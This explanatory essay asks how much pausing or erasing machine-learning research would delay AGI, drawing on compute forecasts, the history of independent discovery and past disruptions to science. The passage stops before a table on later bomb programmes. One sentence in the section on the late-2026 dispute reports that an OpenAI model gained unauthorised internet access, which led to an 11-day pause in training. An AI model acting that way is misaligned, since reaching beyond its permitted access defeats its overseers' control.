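# Would pausing or erasing machine-learning research delay artificial general intelligence?

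## What would be paused or erased, and what counts as a delay?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions vary, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses a looser one, under which AGI matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks.

Most companies trying to build AGI rely on machine learning, a branch of computing in which software learns from examples. Machine learning in turn relies on things that other people made for other purposes. Its chips developed from video-game hardware, its data come largely from text and pictures that people put on the web, and much of its money comes from firms that became rich through advertising, shopping and software. This makes it hard to say how much later AGI would arrive if machine-learning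 research stopped or its results disappeared. Any answer is an estimate, and estimates often differ because people have different interventions in mind.

### Machine learning and its hardware

In machine learning, a programmer writes a procedure that finds rules in data, rather than writing the rules directly as in ordinary software. This procedure produces a model, which is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights.

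Training sets those numbers. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the right one, shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large share of the written web. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Inference is running a finished model for users.

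All of this consists of multiplying and adding numbers, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. They call computing power in general "compute". Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model, and experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas. The usual hardware is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first developed to draw images on a screen. Training a model requires thousands of simple calculations at the same time, which a GPU can carry out.

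A frontier laboratory is a company that builds the most capable models at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples.

### Six interventions that people confuse

The word "pause" covers several of the interventions below, and each leaves a different part of the system running.

| Intervention | What stops or disappears | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one laboratory | One company's staff, models and plans | Its rivals and the published literature |
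| Pause on large training runs | Training of models above a set size | Small experiments, theory, use of existing models |
| Research pause | Machine-learning research as a whole | Existing results and models; progress in chips |
| Compute freeze | Growth in the computing power used for AI | Research into better methods |
| Knowledge erasure | The results and skills of machine learning | Chips, data, money, the rest of technology |
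| Deeper erasure | All of that, and the chips or the web as well | Older science and industry |

Removing one laboratory would cause the least delay of these cases if its competitors are close behind. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

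A pause on large training runs is much narrower than a research pause, although public debate often treats them as one. Researchers who may not train a giant model can still look for better methods on small ones. Even a strict rule leaves such gaps. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, includes a temporary halt that would make frontier training impossible by requiring companies to devote all their computing power to serving outside customers. The document still predicts that people would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply, and it warns that companies might generate and store training data for later use.

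The same document describes partial measures. Under one, a company would spend at least 70% of its computing power on customers and 25% on openly published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Under another, only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, could help with AI research. Both measures would slow the work without stopping it, so neither is a pause in the strict sense.

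Interventions on hardware also vary in severity. A compute freeze holds total computing power at its current level. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint, argues for a harsher "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. As older chips went out of service, the computing power available for training would shrink.

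Knowledge erasure is a thought experiment that nobody proposes as policy. It separates the role of knowledge from that of hardware by removing all papers, code, trained models and practical skill while leaving the data centres in place. The experiment must specify whether people still know that large neural networks work (these are the layered functions behind modern models). Someone who knew this would have a great advantage even after forgetting every technique, because it is among the field's most valuable results, so a strict erasure removes it too. The experiment must also account for what people could learn from the hardware. A modern data-centre GPU contains circuits for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use, and an engineer who examined one after the erasure could guess part of what its designers had in mind. Deeper erasures address this by also removing the chips, or the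 web and its text, but any delay would then reflect the loss of much more than machine learning.

### The length of a pause and the length of a delay

Counterfactual delay is the date AGI arrives after an intervention minus the date it would have arrived without it. A five-year pause can delay AGI by five years if all progress stops and then resumes at its old speed. The delay can be shorter if chips keep improving in the meantime, because researchers then return to a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that allows fast progress. It can be longer if skilled people change careers and investors put their money elsewhere.

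Recent modelling shows that a pause can be much longer than the delay it causes. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and got a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two or three days. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. One reason the delay is so short is that researchers keep finding improvements during the six weeks, and the postponed run can use them when it starts.

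A much shorter interruption can cause a longer delay if it recurs. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout the period in which AI systems take over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and the estimates for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. They also come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. The comparison with a single postponement is more secure than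 the numbers, because delays add up when every generation of models must wait.

The estimates also show that the length of a delay depends on the milestone. The same rule delays the second milestone about twice as long as the first, so a figure for "AGI" means little until its author says which capability counts as AGI. There is no finite figure if AGI would never have arrived anyway, because the intervention then delays nothing, or if a pause never ends, because it may then prevent AGI altogether.

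### Effective compute

To turn an intervention into a date, forecasters need some measure of progress. A common choice is effective compute:

effective compute = A × C

Here C is training compute and A is a multiplier for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods. If a new method reaches the old performance with half the operations, A doubles. Training compute can be split further:

C = spending × operations per dollar

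Spending depends on investors and companies, operations per dollar depend on the chip industry, and A depends on machine-learning research. A research pause acts on A, a compute freeze acts on C, and a knowledge erasure resets A to an early value without changing the chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, OpenAI probably owned over $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock had been growing about 2.2 times a year, a rate that can stand in for the growth of spending. If operations per dollar also grow 1.3 times a year, so that the price of a calculation halves in a little over two and a half years, effective compute in this example grows by 3.5 × 2.2 × 1.3, or about tenfold, each year.

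Suppose that AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. The number is only illustrative, because nobody knows the true threshold or whether a single one exists. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the wait in years is log(1,000) divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If the rate changes partway, we calculate the time for each period separately.

| Scenario | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to threshold | Delay in years |
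|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10 | 3.0 | – |
| Spending stays level; chips and methods improve | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Compute freeze; methods improve as before | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| One-year research pause; compute keeps growing | 2.9 for a year, then 10 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| One-year research pause; spending stays level that year | 1.3 for a year, then 10 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| The same, and methods later improve only 2.5 times a year | 1.3 for a year, then 7.2 | 4.4 | 1.4 |

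The last three rows all describe a one-year pause. It delays AGI by about six months if data centres keep adding better chips, and by nearly seventeen months if investors hold back and enough researchers leave to slow the work afterwards.

The example wrongly treats A and C as independent. Researchers need experiment compute to find better methods, so a freeze on C would probably slow A as well. In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete. If that is right, the example's 2.5-year delay for a compute freeze is too short.

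Several well-known forecasting models multiply today's A by C, all the training compute a developer has ever accumulated. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that this gives wrong results when computing power falls suddenly. If a company loses nine-tenths of its chips, dividing C by ten exaggerates the slowdown, because it implies that the company's best model becomes worse overnight even though the company still has the weights. Leaving C unchanged understates the slowdown, because it implies that each new method also improves training runs that finished years ago. The analysis instead counts each operation at the efficiency of the methods in use when the company spent it. Multiplying A by C is still a reasonable guide when changes are gradual.

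Finally, current trends may not continue even without an intervention. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and deploying its product. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster, which current trends would place around 2030, would arrive around 2035 even without a pause. Measuring a pause against the faster trend would wrongly attribute this slowdown to the pause.

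### The dispute in late 2026

These distinctions now matter in practice. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to slow its gains in capability. The same month, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after one gained unauthorised internet access, then resumed after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week postponement of model training, and OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, whereas Lifland and his colleagues want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible.

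The disagreement over policy reflects an older one about whether technological progress is inevitable. One view is that AGI is nearly inevitable: once the chips, data and money exist, somebody will build it, and removing a laboratory or even a whole literature changes the date only a little. Fisher and Severini trace a strong form of this view to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1983 that the arrival of superhuman machines was more certain than the technical route to them. He later added that the prize would be too great for competitors to pass up. The opposite view is that the date is contingent on decisions, institutions and accidents that could have been different. The Mint article is close to this view, since it says that a global pause on frontier training could last a decade or more.

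Many people hold intermediate views. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project believes people cannot prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but could delay it until 2040. According to Fisher and Severini, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers such a transformation likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. Fisher and Severini conclude that such disputes depend less on the details of AI systems than on beliefs about how technology has changed in the past.

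## Do inventions arrive once their ingredients exist, whoever is looking?

People who consider AGI nearly inevitable often point out that many discoveries were made independently by two or more people at about the same time. Sociologists call such a discovery a multiple, and one made by only a single person or team a singleton. If most discoveries are multiples, losing an inventor delays an invention only until the next person makes it, and the time between the first and second discoveries measures that delay.

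### The case for inevitability

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any one inventor. For example, at least six men claimed to have invented the electric railway. They thought that once railways and electric motors existed, somebody was bound to combine them.

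Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, argued that multiples are the normal case and singletons the exceptions that need explaining. He held that many singletons would have become multiples if news of the first discovery had not spread, because researchers usually drop a problem when they hear that somebody else has published. Work that stays hidden gives a partial test of this. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish kept many of his findings to himself and that other people later made the same discoveries. Merton (1963) added that scientists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly noticed multiples over the previous century and a half.

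The psychologist Dean Simonton later merged Ogburn and Thomas's list with similar ones to get 1,546 cases. He counted how many had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. According to Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants*, a popular book that defends inevitability, these counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Simonton also found that eminent scientists took part in more multiples than obscure ones. The physicist Lord Kelvin had 30. Kelly compares discovery to a lottery in which the greatest discoverers buy the most tickets.

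Kelly also uses evidence from societies that had little or no contact. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Adding the Americas lowered it to 0.85. Some of this order is unavoidable, since people need thread before they can make cloth. But pottery also came before metalwork everywhere, for no obvious technical reason.

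Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply this history to AI. They note that inventions depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. They think people discover this "tech tree" of dependencies rather than design it.

Barnett and his co-authors offer two kinds of evidence. The first is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium, and in 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The second is the convergence of isolated societies, which they compare to the separate evolution of similar camera-like eyes in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a civilisation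 that had developed separately from theirs for over 10,000 years, yet the Aztecs also had irrigated farming, cities built on grids, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that humanity will therefore develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They also argue that bans on very useful technologies fail, and that AI systems able to replace workers completely will arrive regardless of who builds them.

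Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. The company benefits if engineers believe that turning down the work would change nothing. This is a good reason to check the history, though it does not make the argument wrong.

### How many discoveries does everybody miss?

A list of multiples contains only discoveries that somebody made. The Poisson distribution gives a way to estimate how many possible discoveries are missing from it. Suppose that each possible discovery attracts, on average, m successful and independent discoverers in a given period, and that chance decides who succeeds. The probability that exactly k people make the discovery is then

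P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

If m = 1, the probability that nobody makes it is e^(−1), or about 37%. The probability that exactly one person makes it is the same, since m^1 / 1! equals 1. That leaves 26% for two or more people: 18% for two, 6% for three and 2% for four or more.

In this imaginary world, multiples would account for 42% of all known discoveries, so a historian could easily write a book about them. Yet more than a third of the possible discoveries would still not have been made by the end of the period. The table gives the same calculation for other values of m.

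| Average number of discoverers (m) | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more make it | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Merton's claim that multiples are the normal case holds only if m is well above 1. Simonton's curve doesn't show that on its own, because the counts follow a Poisson distribution whether m is large or small. A good fit suggests that luck plays a large part in who finds what, but there could still be many discoveries that nobody makes.

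A discovery that everybody misses in one period may still be made in the next. With m = 1 and unchanged conditions, 14% of possible discoveries are still unmade after two periods and 5% after three. Whether this delay is short depends on whether a period lasts five years or fifty.

The model also assumes that every discovery is equally likely, which is clearly false, so the real value of m must vary by kind of discovery. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. A career contains many projects, so this supports Merton less strongly than it seems to. Only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, and if they were on average halfway through, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. A later study of structural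 biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure in one database, found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. The figure for American patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the number of successful applications (about 6.3 million).

Clancy then considers an idea that a researcher abandons. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54–67%. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. For an important idea, Clancy uses a yearly chance of 10% as an illustration, which lowers the chance that everybody misses it for twenty years to 12%. He concludes that the major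 advances in science and technology are robust but the minor ones are not, and that the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards.

The technology writer Brian Potter reports a much higher rate in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had plausibly worked on the same thing. He found some kind of multiple effort in 105 cases, and more than one success or near-success in 72, or 38%. Potter suspects that his rate is higher than Clancy's because he looked only at very important inventions. His list also includes some inventions whose importance became clear only later, such as electrical induction, and he treats this as weak evidence against Clancy's worry about overlooked ideas. The evidence is also weak because the list could not include an overlooked idea that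 nobody ever found.

In the table, a share of 38% corresponds to an m of about 0.9, at which people would miss 41% of comparable inventions in the period. The 41% isn't a literal estimate, because Potter's inventions have no common search period, but even his high rate of multiples is consistent with people missing many inventions.

Wars are a more direct test, because they separate groups of scientists who would otherwise read each other's work. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two sides' topics grew less similar each year, so they did not keep making the same discoveries in parallel. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans hardly worked on. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he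 learned in about 1990 that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Still, the end of that isolation did not obviously transform American mathematics, perhaps because each side had already found the most important results.

### Was it the same invention?

The number of multiples also depends on what counts as the same invention. *What Technology Wants* cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison. Ridley, in *Why does nobody see new technology coming?*, counts 21 people with a good claim to the invention, including Edison. Their bulbs differed in filament, shape and voltage, and the early ones were of little practical use. The bulb had many inventors if it is defined as light from an electrically heated wire, but very few if it must last long enough to light a house.

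Kelly reports an estimate by the inventor Danny Hillis that tens of thousands of people may think of the same possibility, but only about one in ten imagines how to do it, one in ten of those works out the details, and one in ten of those gets a working device. Kelly concludes that only the general idea is inevitable, not the particular version.

His best example comes from nuclear physics. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, working in secret from each other, all found the four-factor formula, which helps predict whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. The historian Spencer Weart compared their versions and found that the teams had stressed different factors and interpreted the results differently. Four teams treated the formula as mere theory, while the other two used it in their experiments, including the one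 that built the bomb.

Similar discoveries can also have very different consequences. Kelly's earlier essay *Progression of the Inevitable* notes that two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor two months after Bell Labs did. Westinghouse saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory, while American companies and agencies invested heavily in semiconductors. If the Americans had lost interest too, historians could still have counted the transistor as a multiple discovery, but the computer industry would have developed later.

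Potter tried to deal with this by separating written descriptions, serious attempts and successes. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented a transistor-like device in 1926 but almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of the time. Potter also had to decide whether inventors had worked independently. Thomas Hancock developed his method of vulcanisation after taking apart a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Potter removed such copies where he could identify them, but says he has probably made mistakes.

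### Inventions that came late

If inventions appear as soon as their ingredients exist, few should turn out to be things people could have made much earlier. Crawford (2022), who has written about the late arrival of the bicycle, the cotton gin and the threshing machine, warns that a long wait is puzzling only if the invention was technically possible and somebody would have bought it.

Potter attempted a count in Construction Physics' *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*. He asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, how much earlier a skilled team in a well-equipped workshop of the period could have built a working example of each invention on his list. The model gave two dates, an "earliest plausible" one and a more cautious "earliest straightforward" one. The blog (Roughly) Daily reprints the results for the 166 inventions that the model dated:

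- For 90% of the inventions, the cautious date was within 50 years of the actual one.
- For more than half, it was within about 10 years.
- For 30 inventions the average gap was over 100 years, and for eight it was over 1,000. All but one of the 30 date from before 1900.
- All 60 inventions made after 1900 came within 50 years of the cautious date, and three-quarters of them came within 10.

Electronic inventions had the shortest waits and medical ones the longest. The dates are an AI model's guesses, and Potter does not vouch for their accuracy. The list also leaves out anything that was possible in 1970 but not yet built, so it must understate the longest waits. Still, the shorter waits after 1900 support the view that modern societies notice opportunities fairly quickly, and AI is much closer to electronics than to medicine.

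Many of the longest gaps between when an invention became possible and when it appeared are shorter than they seem. A carpenter in antiquity could have built a dandy horse, the wooden two-wheeler that preceded the bicycle, but it was not a very practical way to travel. A useful bicycle needed late-nineteenth-century manufacturing methods. Other gaps are harder to explain away. Potter thinks people could have used the safety pin, and the hot blast that saves fuel in iron-making, long before anyone thought of them. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, combined a physical effect known for over 30 years with a feedback circuit familiar to engineers. According to the historian Joan Bromberg, too few Americans knew both fields in 1951 for the combination to seem natural.

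The most famous case is Mesoamerica. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago points out that people there put wheels on children's toys and built long paved roads, but had no carts or wagons. The usual explanation is that they lacked animals strong enough to pull them. Drago answers that handcarts and wheelbarrows need no animals, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He takes his archaeology from a popular blog, so his account of why carts were missing is less certain than their absence. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations all made. Both sides have a point, because Mesoamericans came up with the wheel independently but did not use it for transport, its most important use.

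### What, when and in what form

Drago named the belief that technology is preordained after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved, and he uses that name as his title. He also has an interest in recruiting, since he co-founded a company called Workshop Labs and wants talented people to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

Drago mainly objects that the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable. If a society never uses a technology, a determinist can reply that the technology offered no decisive advantage there, or that not enough time has passed. Drago also notices that the essay begins with the claim that inventions appear almost spontaneously when conditions are right, but ends with the narrower claim that nobody can prevent those that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. He argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive,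 as governments did when they subsidised solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal.

Other critics of the essay argue that small events can have enormous effects. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. His decision is a good reason to doubt that the future is fixed, but it is little evidence of how soon inventions come in a world that avoids such a war. Movable type is a more relevant example. Printers in China had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but Chinese needs thousands of characters, and the method transformed society only in Europe, where an alphabet made it cheap. A defender of inevitability can reply that computers eventually made Chinese as easy to print as English, but that took most of a millennium, so the reply doesn't support any claim about when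 an invention will arrive.

Much of the dispute comes from treating three claims as one. The first, that somebody will eventually make an important invention, has good support, at least where many people want it and can see that it is possible. The second, that it will arrive at a particular time, has much less support. Isolated societies often made the same inventions centuries or millennia apart, so their convergence is almost no help in predicting dates. Only 22 of the 53 innovations in Troeng's catalogue also appeared in the Americas. The third claim, that an invention will take a particular form, is the weakest, and even Kelly rejects it.

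Barnett and colleagues argue mainly for the first claim. They accept that barriers can delay a technology, and that regulation may too. So their essay could be right about where technology is heading even if a research pause would delay AGI by decades.

When an invention arrives also depends on its form, because a first version may be useless. John Loud patented a ballpoint pen in 1888, but practical ones appeared only in the 1930s. How long pausing or erasing research would delay AGI depends on when somebody builds a system that works well, which may be long after many people have had the idea.

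Hindsight makes all of this look more certain than it was. Ridley, who thinks the world would have had light bulbs and search engines without their famous inventors, is puzzled that almost nobody predicts such things. He sat on a House of Lords committee whose 2018 report on AI never mentions large language models. If experts cannot predict the next invention, they cannot be sure that enough people are looking for it.

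### How long until the second discoverer?

To estimate delay, we need to know how long after the first discoverer someone else would have made the same discovery. That gap is often short for well-known multiples, which are discoveries that two or more people made independently.

| Discovery | Gap between independent discoverers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Hours between the two filings | Barnett and colleagues |
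| Transistor | Two months | *What Technology Wants* |
| Jet engine | One month or one year, depending on the dates used | Barnett and colleagues; *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* |
| Electron microscope | About a year | *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* |
| Logarithms | Three years | *What Technology Wants* |
| Special relativity | Ten years or more, as a biographer's estimate | *What Technology Wants* |

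The last row, unlike the others, estimates what would have happened without Albert Einstein. His biographer Walter Isaacson believes somebody else would have found the theory, but not for at least ten years. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics by 1905, but according to Isaacson they could not take the final step even after reading Einstein's paper.

Patent disputes give a larger sample. Kelly cites a study by the economist Adam Jaffe of cases in which two parties claimed the same invention. In 45% of them, both could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70% within a year. Both figures fit a simple model in which the rival succeeds at random, on average ten months after the first party. If this held for inventions in general, losing any one inventor would usually delay an invention by less than a year.

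It does not hold in general, because a dispute arises only when two people finish at nearly the same time. A rival who would have needed another eight years never appears in the data, since the invention is public by then and there is no reason to repeat the work. Clancy's rates are biased the other way, because they include many papers that few other people would have wanted to write. A chance of 2–3% a year implies an average wait of roughly 33 to 50 years for the next discoverer, and his illustrative 10% for important ideas implies about ten years. The wait for a single discovery could therefore plausibly be anywhere from less than a year to several decades. It should be nearer the short end for a problem as crowded and well funded as AGI, except where progress depends on an idea that few people consider promising.

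These gaps apply most directly to removing one person or laboratory while everyone else keeps working. A research pause would also stop the other potential discoverers, so a history of multiple independent discoveries gives no reason to expect progress during the pause. After a knowledge erasure, people could search again, but they would have to find many ideas, and the delays would add up wherever one idea depends on another. Ten dependent steps would take about eight years if each took ten months, and a century if each took ten years.

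## What happened when other fields were stopped, scattered or forgotten?

No modern science has been completely paused or erased, but partial pauses and erasures are common. Governments have dismissed scientists or restricted their funding, wars have destroyed laboratories and cut researchers off from foreign journals, and factories have closed before anybody wrote down their methods.

Most studies of these events measure how much research people produced, by counting papers, citations or patents. They don't measure how much later a given result arrived, so estimating a delay from them requires an extra assumption.

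### Lost people and lost buildings

German and Austrian universities lost scientists and buildings within about a dozen years. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists in 1933, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Neither loss depended on how well a department's research was going, so economists can treat them almost as experiments. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used them to compare the value of scientists with that of buildings and equipment.

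He found that losing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run (a standard deviation measures how widely output normally varies), and output remained lower in the long run. Losing 10% of a department's physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded.

This suggests that scattering researchers does more lasting harm than wrecking their workplaces. But many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and kept working, so other countries gained part of what Germany lost. Waldinger's figures measure the loss to the departments, which overstates the loss to science as a whole. Similarly, if one AI company closed and its rivals hired the staff, the field would lose less than the company did. In a worldwide research pause, researchers would have no rival to join and would have to find other kinds of work.

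Equipment may also matter more today than it did in the 1930s. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment published substantially less, and the reduction lasted. AI researchers depend heavily on equipment, but most of it is mass-produced chips, which a laboratory can replace more easily than a unique instrument if manufacturers have enough to sell.

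### Lost access and lost money

The First World War cut scientists off from results produced on the other side, though most of them kept their jobs. Clancy's account of the collapse in citations between the two sides comes from *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018), which also examines how the separation affected research. The separation lasted from 1914 to 1926, according to the paper. It continued after the war because Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its wartime partners.

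The economists compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the same war, so a difference between them is more likely to come from lost access to foreign research than from conscription or shortages. The scientists who had relied on foreign work became less productive relative to the others, and they produced less research that later earned a Nobel Prize nomination. They also introduced fewer new scientific words, which the economists used as a sign of new ideas, and fewer of their new words later appeared in patents.

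Much of the damage came from losing access to a small number of papers. Iaria and colleagues found that productivity fell twice as far among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%. The most prolific scientists lost the most output in absolute terms. If machine learning is similar, erasing only its few best results could do much of the harm of erasing everything. A research pause would avoid this kind of loss if the literature stayed open, but not if the pause pushed the remaining work into secrecy.

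The American limits on stem-cell research are closer to a government policy on AI. Human embryonic stem cells come from early embryos and can develop into any tissue in the body. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Furman and colleagues point out that the same policy allowed the first federal funding for such research, so ITIF (2012), a technology-policy think tank, overstates the restriction when it describes it as a ban on federal funding. Scientists could also still study newer lines with non-federal money.

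Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected comparison group from the change in the affected group. They found that American research on these cells fell 35–40% below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, thanks mainly to researchers at elite American institutions and to Americans who worked with partners abroad.

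"Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune", in *The Scientist*, goes further, arguing that the restriction increased total funding worldwide because state governments, companies and charities stepped in. It is an opinion article written while the policy was still in force, and it does not show that the new money exceeded what the federal government would have spent. But the new money helps explain why the shortfall was brief.

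If progress in a field depends on its total output so far, three years at 35–40% below the expected level would lose roughly 1.05 to 1.2 years of work. American research would then run about a year late unless scientists later made up the difference. The worldwide delay would be smaller, because foreign laboratories kept working. Governments have cut funding for AI research too, though never everywhere at once.

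### Skill that nobody wrote down

Scientists in all these cases kept their textbooks. People who think a field can never lose its knowledge are usually thinking of textbooks or other explicit knowledge, which can be put into words, equations or diagrams. Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on through practice and contact without fully writing it down. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how, and children learn to ride by trying rather than by reading instructions.

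The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied this distinction to a technology that most experts thought nobody could forget. They accept that explicit knowledge is nearly indestructible once enough people have copies, but a skill can die out when its practitioners retire without training anyone. If designing and making nuclear weapons depends on such skills, and everybody stopped for long enough, people would still have diagrams of the bomb but could not build one just by following them. They would have to reinvent part of the technology, so nuclear weapons would, in this qualified sense, have been uninvented.

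"Long enough" means something like two generations. MacKenzie and Spinardi use that figure as an example in their longer version of the argument, a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The chapter presents evidence from the original bomb project, interviews with designers and the countries that built bombs later.

By early 1943 physicists already understood how an atomic bomb would work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of the Los Alamos laboratory, had guessed that three experienced theorists and about three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

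Most of the extra work was practical. The engineers had to mould high explosives into precise shapes without cracks or bubbles, and detonate them at many points almost simultaneously. They also needed containers that molten plutonium would not corrode. The one serious surprise in the physics was that plutonium from reactors emitted far more stray neutrons than the early laboratory samples, so the laboratory had to abandon its simpler plutonium design in July 1944.

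After another half century of work, bomb design still could not be done just by following instructions. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but did not fully trust them, and sometimes nobody knew why a program had given the right answer. They counted a prediction as good if the explosion's actual energy was within 25% of it.

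Experienced designers filled these gaps with judgement. A newcomer with the right training in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully skilled. By one count, the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to write down everything he knew in a secret textbook and given up.

The designers had a reason to stress how hard their work was. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and they could argue that without tests the country would lose essential skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban also considered tacit knowledge important, as did computer specialists who might have been expected to defend their programs. A stronger reservation is that these people designed compact, highly efficient weapons that left little room for error, while a simple, heavy bomb demands less judgement.

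### Copying the bomb

Countries that built the bomb later are a better test, because they knew it was possible. If plans and public physics were enough, these programmes should have been much faster than the first. The dates below come from *Knowing Machines*, and several are approximate.

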